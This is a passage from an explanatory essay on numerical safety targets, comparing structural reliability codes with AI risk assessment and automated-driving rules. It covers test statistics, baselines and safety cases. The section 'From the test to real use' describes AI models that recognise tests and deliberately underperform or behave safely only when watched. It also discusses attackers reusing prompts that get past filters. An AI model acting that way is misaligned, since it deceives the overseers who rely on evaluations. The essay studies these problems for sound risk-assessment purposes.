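Under the frequentist interpretation, the number is a prediction. If 100,000 similar buildings each have a yearly failure probability of 1 in 100,000, about one should fail each year. JCSS rules out this interpretation for structural design because the data are too scarce.

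Under the formal interpretation, the whole calculation is a procedure for reproducing designs that have worked, and the probability has no meaning of its own. This avoids any conflict with collapse statistics, but it also makes the number useless for weighing costs, because multiplying it by the loss from a collapse would not give an expected loss.

JCSS prefers a Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses how strongly a well-informed person should believe that a structure will fail. Individual estimates may be wrong, but they should be right on average over many decisions, provided that the judgements behind them aren't systematically optimistic or pessimistic. JCSS tries to avoid such bias by calibrating to common practice. The judgements also come from a large group of experts instead of the engineer whose design is under review.

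Leaving gross errors out of a failure calculation distorts some decisions more than others. Suppose a building has a yearly failure probability of 10 in a million from ordinary causes and another 40 in a million from gross errors. Extra steel that halves the first number prevents 5 failures in a million, whether or not the errors are counted, so the calculation can still show whether the steel is worth its price, as long as the steel doesn't affect failures from gross errors. But an owner who compared the 10 with a safety limit of 20 would wrongly conclude that the building passes, when the total is 50. The owner would also miss the better investment, since checks that caught half the errors would prevent 20 failures in a million.

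*Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) argues that engineers should express safety as two separate numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone the structure is to gross errors. This seems better than adjusting one number to cover both, because different precautions reduce each kind of risk.

### AI has no long record of accepted designs

To calibrate a target for AI in the same way, a regulator would calculate the failure probability of systems that have proved acceptable over a long period. But people have used chatbots on a large scale only since late 2022, and developers replace models within months.

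Wide use over a few years is weak evidence of safety. Proske describes how French engineers enthusiastically began building cable bridges in 1830 and completed more than 200 within a few years. The enthusiasm ended in 1850, when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed and killed over 200 people. A code writer who calibrated a target failure probability to these bridges in the 1840s would have copied a widespread practice whose dangers were not yet clear.

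Calibration is even harder when catastrophes are rare. The world has about 5 million bridges, so at the rate Proske observed, about 600 collapse each year, and engineers can learn from them. Four years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 53%. Calibration to experience is more realistic for frequent, limited harms, such as an AI assistant's errors in patient records, because hospitals can count them.

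AI developers and regulators could instead compare a new system with something that already exists. The result depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

### At least as good as what exists

European railways have a rule known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which means "globally at least as good". A new rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service, so one hazard may increase if others fall enough to make up for it.

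The rule suits AI systems that take over an existing task. A hospital could measure how often nurses dangerously misrank emergency patients, say 1 in 2,000, and require a triage assistant to do no worse. The assistant could miss slightly more strokes than the nurses if it missed fewer heart attacks and caused no more harm in total. Developers of automated vehicles make a similar comparison with human drivers.

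The hospital would still have to check that the comparison is fair. Nurses mostly make their mistakes separately, while every copy of an assistant may make the same mistake on the same day. And if the assistant is so cheap that the hospital starts using it for decisions no nurse made before, there is no existing error rate to match.

For the worst harms a frontier model could cause, no comparable system has a known safety record. A developer could use its previous model as the baseline, but a model that has been on sale for six months is a much weaker reference than a railway that has run for 30 years. If the old model had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a new one that is "no worse" may have the same chance, possibly without anyone knowing the risk of either model.

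### "No worse than the last model"

Safety can also decline unnoticed through a series of such comparisons. Suppose a developer tests each model on 10,000 requests and blocks a release only if the new model fails significantly more often than the last one, at the usual 5% level. The first model fails 1% of the time, and each later model's true failure rate is 1.1 times the previous model's. The test will miss the first decline about five times in six. With fresh tests for every comparison, all four later models will pass about 44% of the time, even though the fifth model's failure rate is 46% higher than the first's. Comparing the fifth model directly with the first would catch the difference about nine times in ten.

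Statisticians use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem in drug trials, where each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the one it is compared with. AI developers could limit the problem by keeping an old model as a permanent reference and testing every new model against it as well.

A constant failure rate doesn't guarantee constant harm either. If every version of a chatbot injures one user per billion requests and the number of requests doubles every year, the chatbot will injure 32 times as many people annually after five years.

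### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A developer deciding about a single release can reasonably look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, because withholding the model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is a strict version of this approach.

If a whole industry follows a limit on marginal risk, total risk can still grow almost without limit, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the probability of a catastrophic attack without AI is 1 in 10,000 per year, and each new model may raise the current risk by up to 10%. The table shows the highest yearly risk that this rule permits. If the baseline is instead fixed at the level without AI, the risk may never be more than 10% above that level.

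| Time | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline, 3 releases a year | Moving baseline, 12 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 3 years | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 320 |
| 5 years | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 33 |

One developer might release three models a year, and the industry as a whole might release twelve. After five years, the industry could have raised the risk about 300-fold even if every release complied with the rule. In practice, not every release would raise the risk by the full amount allowed, and better defences could reduce it, but the rule doesn't require smaller increases or better defences.

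GAMAB's baseline also moves, but in the opposite direction. Each new railway must be at least as safe as the reference, so the requirement tightens when a safer railway opens and becomes the new reference. A marginal-risk rule that allows small increases can only loosen as models add risk. The allowance for increases matters more than the movement of the baseline.

A regulator could fix the baseline at a certain date, or at the tools available without AI. OpenAI does something similar in its threshold for AI research, which compares the speed of progress with 2024. A fixed baseline gets harder to use over time, because testers have to estimate what an attacker could have done with tools that few people still use. It can also be unfair to later developers. If another developer has already published the weights of a dangerous model, blocking a new one with the same abilities may prevent little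 harm.

The regulator could therefore combine a marginal-risk test with the industry-wide limit described earlier. If the industry's total risk already exceeds that limit, a small marginal risk is a reason to look for other ways to reduce the total, such as better defences against attacks, rather than to raise the limit.

### What a nominal AI probability would leave out

A developer can already calculate a nominal failure probability for an AI system with the kind of risk model described earlier. If a regulator standardised the assumptions about attackers and safeguards, as JCSS does for loads and strengths, estimates from different companies would at least be comparable. When each developer chooses its own assumptions, a lower estimate may only reflect more optimism.

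The calculation would also cover only the failures its developer had thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Gross errors in AI could include an engineer who disables a filter by mistake, a hospital that connects an assistant to the wrong records, or a tester who evaluates a different version from the one on sale. The better the safeguards, the more such errors matter. Suppose that a filter reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. If a mistake leaves the filter off for 1% of the year, less than four days, the probability rises to about 11 in a million. An attacker who waited for that gap would raise it further.

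For buildings, collapse records show that errors and hidden margins roughly offset each other, so the real failure rate is fairly close to the calculated one. No such record exists for catastrophic AI failures, so a developer can't assume that the factors its calculation omits will also cancel out. The 1983 proposal for two numbers would suit AI better than a single probability. A developer would report the nominal probability with evidence about its own errors, such as how many hours its filters were off last year and how often outside checkers found that the system in use differed from the one the developer had tested.

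## Showing that an AI system meets a target

An engineer can calculate that an office block has about a 1 in a million chance of collapsing this year without waiting to see how often such buildings collapse. Laboratories break steel samples to measure how much their strength varies, weather stations record wind and snow, and a physical model predicts how much load a frame of a given strength can carry. The measurements mostly cover ordinary strengths and storms, and engineers use the model to calculate the probability of a rare collapse from them. Without the model, supporting the Eurocode's annual target of 1.3 in a million would require observing about 2.3 million building-years with no collapse.

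The model works because structures respond smoothly to load. A beam that holds 20 kN will also hold 19 kN, so engineers can add a margin and know that it lowers the risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and that there is usually no single kind of stress for which a designer could add a margin. AI models have the same problem. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may answer it after a small change of wording, and no formula gives the distance from either wording to the limit state. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on running the system and counting failures.

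### How much a clean test record can support

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p that remains is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence limit on p.

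| Target Pf per request | Clean trials needed | Cost at 1 cent per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | $11 billion |

A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would need a failure rate of 1 in 365 billion to cause only one serious injury a year. The 1-cent price is invented and leaves out the cost of checking the answers. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester who finds one failure needs about 474,000 trials, compared with 300,000 with no failures.

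Long tasks are much harder to test. If a coding agent works for eight hours per task, completing 300,000 tasks without a failure takes 2.4 million hours of operation. When the developer releases a new model, it has to start the count again unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply.

Many public safety tests are far smaller than this. AdvBench, a well-known test, has 520 harmful prompts, and a model that passes all of them supports only the claim that its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 170. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much passing such tests should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. Passing 458 prompts without a failure makes a 1% failure rate ten times less likely relative to a 0.5% rate. Passing all 520 lowers the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000, relative to 1 in 2,000, by only 23%. Kaur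 concludes that current tests are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A reported failure rate of 0% doesn't support any upper limit on the true failure rate unless the report also gives the number of trials. Even then, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers count different things. One OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a Google result, a challenge counts as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A reader therefore can't apply the rule of three to these numbers as if each came from a series of independent trials.

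### Two warnings from 1993

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers flight software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

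AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a system cheaply. Safeguards that are rarely needed are also quick to test, because testers can supply inputs much faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 16 days. Similarly, a developer could test a filter on a larger number of dangerous requests in a day than it would receive in a year of normal use, if testers could write enough different ones.

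Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no other knowledge should believe after watching a program run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for at least another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half. A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more would take a billion failure-free hours of testing.

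Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the average time between failures only 3.6-fold, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need new evidence of reliability after each one. A developer who retrains a chatbot to block a newly discovered jailbreak has the same problem, since retraining may change its answers to other requests.

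Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but people now doubted the tests themselves, including whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. If an AI grader misses half of a chatbot's dangerous answers, the developer needs twice as many clean trials to support the same limit. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier one.

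### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence about a program's reliability before they test it. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, this evidence counts as extra hours of failure-free operation. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, a tester who wants a 50% chance of another million failure-free hours needs earlier evidence worth 999,000 such hours. Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from evidence other than the test.

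A developer's past record provides only limited evidence that a new system meets its target. If n earlier products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the earlier products met their targets and that the new one resembles them. Both assumptions are doubtful for a frontier model that differs from its predecessor in size, training and abilities.

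Assessors can also disagree about how much the earlier evidence is worth. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a cautious way to handle this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some level, then works out the least favourable conclusion those beliefs allow. This keeps convenient assumptions out of the result, but the result may be too pessimistic to be useful.

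*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more testing can reduce confidence in a system when the other evidence is weak and the tests may not be independent. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the tests are independent and the system fails once in 1,000 uses, which is acceptable. The other possibility is that the system fails once in 10 uses and the tests are so alike that passing one means passing all of them. The system would pass 3,000 tests in a row only 5% of the time in the first case, but 90% of the time in the second. After 3,000 passes, the assessor should therefore be only about 33% sure that the system is acceptable, down from 90%. The same doubt applies to a test set made from thousands of rewordings of a few questions.

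### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller tests

Since 2025, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. A plain test records only whether an answer was acceptable, so trying each prompt once will rarely distinguish one that leads to a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries from one that does so once in a trillion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures the probability that each prompt produces a given behavior. This often does not require repeated sampling, because a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it might produce. The paper then examines how the highest probability among the prompts grows as the number of prompts increases. If that probability is written as 10⁻ˣ, x shrinks by a roughly constant factor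 in the paper's data with every tenfold increase in prompts.

For example, the worst of 100 prompts might have a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the pattern continues, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without seeing a dangerous answer could then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce one about once in 2,400 tries.

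Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts about dangerous chemicals and organisms to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for checking a target, since the targets for neighbouring consequence classes in EN 1990 differ only by a factor of seven or eight. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method also relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test, and assumes that real prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

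Other methods estimate how often a single prompt will lead to a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a copy of the model so that it fails much more often, then correct for the change. If the altered copy produces a certain bad answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. For events with a probability below 1 in 10 million whose estimates the researchers could check, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples on a small model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

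The largest model they tried had 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and many of the events were as simple as a particular word appearing in the output. An altered copy may also miss one of the ways the original can fail, which usually makes the estimate too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the unaltered model, pausing to give more of the remaining effort to half-finished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. They report better efficiency on modern large models too, but the method depends on recognising which half-finished answers are dangerous.

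A system can look safe only because the search for failures missed them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one existing method often finds no triggering input for the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. Developers should therefore first test a method on rare events whose probability they already know.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates the risk of individual questions and uses the results to forecast the worst risk among new ones. The forecasts were reliable in a test that used 30% of 7,725 questions to predict the other 70%. But the 7,725 were made up of 309 questions in 25 wordings each, so the test is better evidence for new wordings than for new subjects.

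### Multiplying the steps from ability to harm

All these methods estimate how often a model produces a bad output. To convert that rate into a probability of harm, a developer needs a risk model like the one used earlier to set a capability threshold.

Splitting a task into steps can let a small test support a much lower limit on the chance that a system completes the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a test in which two early Gemini models tried to reproduce a research paper. The task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten of its unaided attempts at every one. If the milestones are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied, and each model's 40 failures support, with 97.5% confidence, a limit of about 1 in 17,000 per attempt at the whole task, or less than 1% across 166 attempts. Multiplying would not be justified if a model that managed the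 first milestone would nearly always manage the rest. The ten failures at the first milestone alone support only a limit of about 31%.

Studies of misuse also multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, but their chains include human actions. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Its users choose representative attacks, divide each into steps, and estimate from past incidents how often attackers succeed without AI. Experts then estimate a range for how much a model with a given test score would improve the attackers' chances at each step. A computer samples repeatedly from these ranges to produce a range for the expected damage per year.

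Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks. They considered four effects of AI: more attackers, more attacks by each one, a better chance of success at each step, and more harm per successful attack. They found that AI increased the risk across types of attack, though for different reasons. Because these effects multiply, expected damage rises about fivefold if AI raises the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, success rate and harm per successful attack by half each.

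Koessler and colleagues mention dividing a biological weapons attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If a group has a 20% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 1 in 3,125 chance of completing all five. If an AI model raised the group's chance at each step to 30%, its chance of completing all five would rise to about 1 in 400.

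The assumption that the steps are independent matters more here than the effect of the model. Suppose one group in five is skilled and has an 80% chance at each step, while the others have a 5% chance. The average chance at each step is still 20%, but a randomly chosen group has about a 1 in 15 chance of completing all five steps. A risk model that multiplied the averages would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 200.

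Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Dropping it is laborious, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45. The models also cover only some of the possible attacks, so their totals are closer to minimum estimates than to upper limits. Nobody can check them against a record of AI catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against past floods.

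These risk models are more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a system meets a target. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of 100, even if both show that blocking help with acquisition would prevent more attacks than blocking help with ideas. A developer could act on that ranking without trusting either damage estimate.

### Asking experts

When there are no data for a step, the number has to come from someone's judgement. Formal methods for collecting such judgements, called expert elicitation, usually involve several experts and a trained facilitator. In one common form, the experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

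According to Jackson and colleagues, few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to judge how one affects the other. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find and have matched specialists on some questions, but it is unknown whether they can do so on highly technical ones. Researchers have also asked language models to answer as experts would. Some of the resulting estimates were close to human ones, but human experts disagree among themselves, so this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular, and this problem becomes more serious as the models get better at recognising what an assessment is for.

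The way an assessor combines experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If three experts put the chance of an event at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 30. Averaging the exponents instead gives 1 in 1,000. A company with a limit of 1 in 100 would fail under the first method and pass under the second, so a regulator should fix the formula in advance and require the company to publish the individual estimates.

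### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. For a triage assistant, the main claim might be that the hospital can safely use it to rank emergency patients. Narrower claims would support that claim, for example that the assistant flags doubtful cases and that nurses catch most of its mistakes, and each would have its own argument and evidence. A safety case can include evidence that doesn't fit into a calculation, such as how the hospital trains its staff.

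Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case at the design stage and update it until the system is retired. Most proposals for frontier AI start the safety case when the model is ready for release, and base it on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with bird-strike tests as only one step in the safety argument.

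They also object to one published example because it bases a claim of no new cyberattack risk directly on test results, without arguing why those results are enough. A badly done safety case becomes what critics call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision someone has already made.

The criticism of timing seems right. For instance, a developer that wants to keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data has to decide that long before the release tests. But starting earlier would not close the whole gap with aerospace. An engine designer can calculate how thickening a blade changes its strength, while an AI developer can't yet calculate how a change in training alters the failure probability. A safety case can make the reasons for trusting a system clear enough to check, but it gives a failure probability only if someone supplies one, which is why Jackson and colleagues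 see quantitative risk models as one kind of evidence within it.

### From the test to real use

An estimate that is correct for the test may still be wrong for the system in use, partly because users ask different questions from the testers. A chatbot might fail on 1 in 1,000 medical questions and 1 in a million others. If 1% of the test questions are medical, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 91,000. If the chatbot then becomes popular with patients and the medical share rises to 10%, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,900, although the model hasn't changed. Developers can reduce this problem by reporting a rate for each kind of question and tracking how the mix changes, but they will still have no rate for new kinds of question.

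A second reason is that attackers search for weak points. An engineer can treat the strongest gust of wind in a year as a random draw, but an attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works and then reuses it. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a filter half of the time and the rest never do. With random prompts, the failure rate is 1 in 2 million, and a tester who draws 300,000 prompts independently at random has about a 74% chance of never drawing a dangerous one. Once someone finds a dangerous prompt and posts it online, the failure rate for anyone who copies it is 50%.

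Skilled attackers working for the developer are a better test of this danger than random prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails to break the system, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With random prompts, it would take about 4,400 without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The 90% figure is the weakest assumption, since outside attackers may be more skilled or more patient than the team. A developer could check it by giving the team systems with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

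The third reason, which has no parallel in structural engineering, is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Kaur warns that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of trials and behaved safely whenever it did. Only 12,000 of 300,000 failure-free trials would then count as evidence about its normal behaviour, and they would support a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. More trials of the same kind would add evidence only slowly, so the developer would do better to study real use or make the tests harder to distinguish from it.

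### The risk of invented precision

A regulator who demands proof of a 1 in a million failure probability may receive a document that states the number without proving it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on how such limits should work. They generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking.

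A company that multiplies its estimates for several steps can easily understate the result without changing any one estimate by much. Taking 20% off each of five estimates lowers the result by about two-thirds. Giving the steps to different outside assessors, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, would make this harder, but the assessors should also examine which attacks the company chose to include.

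The aviation rules that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 left software out of the failure calculation, because available methods couldn't support a numerical limit for software errors. The rules relied on good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying software by a method that can't show it meets that requirement. Some engineers they respect reject probabilities for software faults as a temptation to self-delusion. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that every claimed failure rate should come with a stated level of confidence.

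That level of confidence can matter more than the rate itself. If a developer is 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses, but thinks it could otherwise fail as often as once in 100, the overall chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Running more of the same tests might never reduce the 5% doubt, because it could come from a faulty grader or an attack that nobody has thought of. A regulator should therefore ask for a range of failure rates and the developer's reasons for doubting it, and compare the upper end of that range with the target, so that a company gains by learning more about its system.

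Regulators can also set targets that tests can confirm. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed a lower failure probability had to rely on separate safety systems for the further reduction.

A hospital could test a triage assistant separately from the nurses who check it. To miss no more than 1 emergency in a million, it could require the assistant to misrank fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies and the nurses to overlook fewer than 1 in 100 of its mistakes. The hospital could support the first figure with 30,000 trials without an error, and the second with 300 planted errors, all of which the nurses catch. Testing the combined system directly would take 3 million trials without an error. The smaller tests are enough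 only if the nurses don't tend to miss the same cases as the assistant, and if they check as carefully after a year of correct rankings as they did in the test.

For a frontier model, no measurable target comes this close to the harm. A regulator could require that skilled attackers find no way past the safeguards in 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result would support a rate of less than one success per 1,000 hours of similar effort. Testers could check this requirement, and a company would find it hard to meet with optimistic assumptions alone. Converting the rate into a probability of catastrophe would still require a risk model.

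## Numerical safety targets for automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather. Of the AI systems in wide use, these come closest to having the data that structural codes use to set acceptable failure probabilities. Crashes are visible, operators can count hours and miles, and human drivers provide a failure rate for comparison. Yet regulators have mostly described the required level of safety in words. The EU has published a numerical target for deaths, but manufacturers don't have to use it.

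### One death in 10 million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles that serve a defined area or fixed route. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, how competent and careful drivers perform, and the state of the art. A footnote suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation".

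Although the regulation is binding, the numerical target is only a suggestion, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules but left the footnote unchanged. The amendment adds requirements for cars that park themselves, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. It also prepares for the removal of a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with these cars.

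A driverless taxi that runs 5,000 hours a year could have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal crash each year and still meet the EU figure. That is nearly 400 times what EN 1990 allows for the collapse of an ordinary building. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 such taxis would kill about three people every four years. By the rule of three, the fleet would need four years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

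### Rebuilding the number from road statistics

The footnote refers to accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars but gives no calculation. A rough one is possible. About 20,600 people died on EU roads in 2022, and the EU had about 290 million cars, vans, trucks and buses. If each covered 12,000 km at an average of 45 km/h, it was on the road for 267 hours, which makes about 77 billion hours in total:

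20,600 / 77 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

About a fifth of the dead were riding motorcycles or mopeds. Without them the rate is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a vehicle that met the EU figure would be roughly twice as safe as present traffic. But the result depends on the assumed speed. At an average of 30 km/h, the same vehicles would spend more hours on the road, and the rate including all deaths would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

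The type of road matters even more. The table uses rounded rates from British accident statistics for 2023 and assumed average speeds.

| Road | Deaths per billion miles | Assumed speed | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1.4 | 60 mph | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rural | 6.5 | 40 mph | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Urban | 5 | 20 mph | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

A motorway is more than three times as safe as a city street per mile but almost equally safe per hour, because an hour of motorway driving covers three times the distance. Under a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an automated taxi in a city would only have to match human drivers, while an automated vehicle on rural roads would have to be more than twice as safe as human drivers there.

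The risk that the limit allows each passenger depends on the type of vehicle too. If all the deaths were passengers, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle-hour would allow someone alone in a taxi twenty times the risk of someone on a shuttle with 20 people aboard. The footnote also doesn't specify whether a death counts when another driver caused the crash.

The baseline also shifts over time. The EU had about 51,000 road deaths in 2001, two and a half times as many as in 2022, so a target based on the older figure would now be far too lax. In the United States, however, the death rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021, from 1.1 to almost 1.4 per 100 million miles. A rule that required automated vehicles only to match the average driver would have loosened because people were driving worse.

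### A design rule for cars that cut in

The EU regulation also contains rules that resemble partial factors, since a manufacturer can check them without calculating a probability. One covers a car that cuts in front of the automated vehicle. The time to collision is how long it would take the two to touch if neither changed speed. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash whenever that time is longer than

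v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary vehicle the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the limit is 3.63 seconds.

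This is a limit state much like the beam's, with the time available in place of strength and the time needed in place of load. The rule permits collisions with cars that cut in closer than this. The number of deaths it allows depends on how often drivers cut in that closely and how bad the resulting crashes are. A regulator could estimate both from traffic recordings and adjust the rule until it matched the target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as Köhler did for the beam. The regulation doesn't connect its design rules to its suggested target.

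### Careful and competent drivers

British law sets its standard in words rather than numbers. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The second aim accounts for changes in how much people travel, which a rate per mile does not. If driverless taxis cause 20% fewer deaths per mile but are so cheap that people travel 25% more, the number of deaths stays the same.

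The principles are still in draft. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that there are ten principles and that the consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026. The UK Government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the behaviour expected of a careful driver under five themes, including anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The government plans to have the detailed legislation in place by the second half of 2027.

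The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its vehicle standards forum approved global rules in June 2026 with the support of China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and a Global Technical Regulation, a template that each country can adopt or ignore, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

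UN Regulation No. 185, the binding version of the rules, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. They have six months to do so from the formal notice, which is dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

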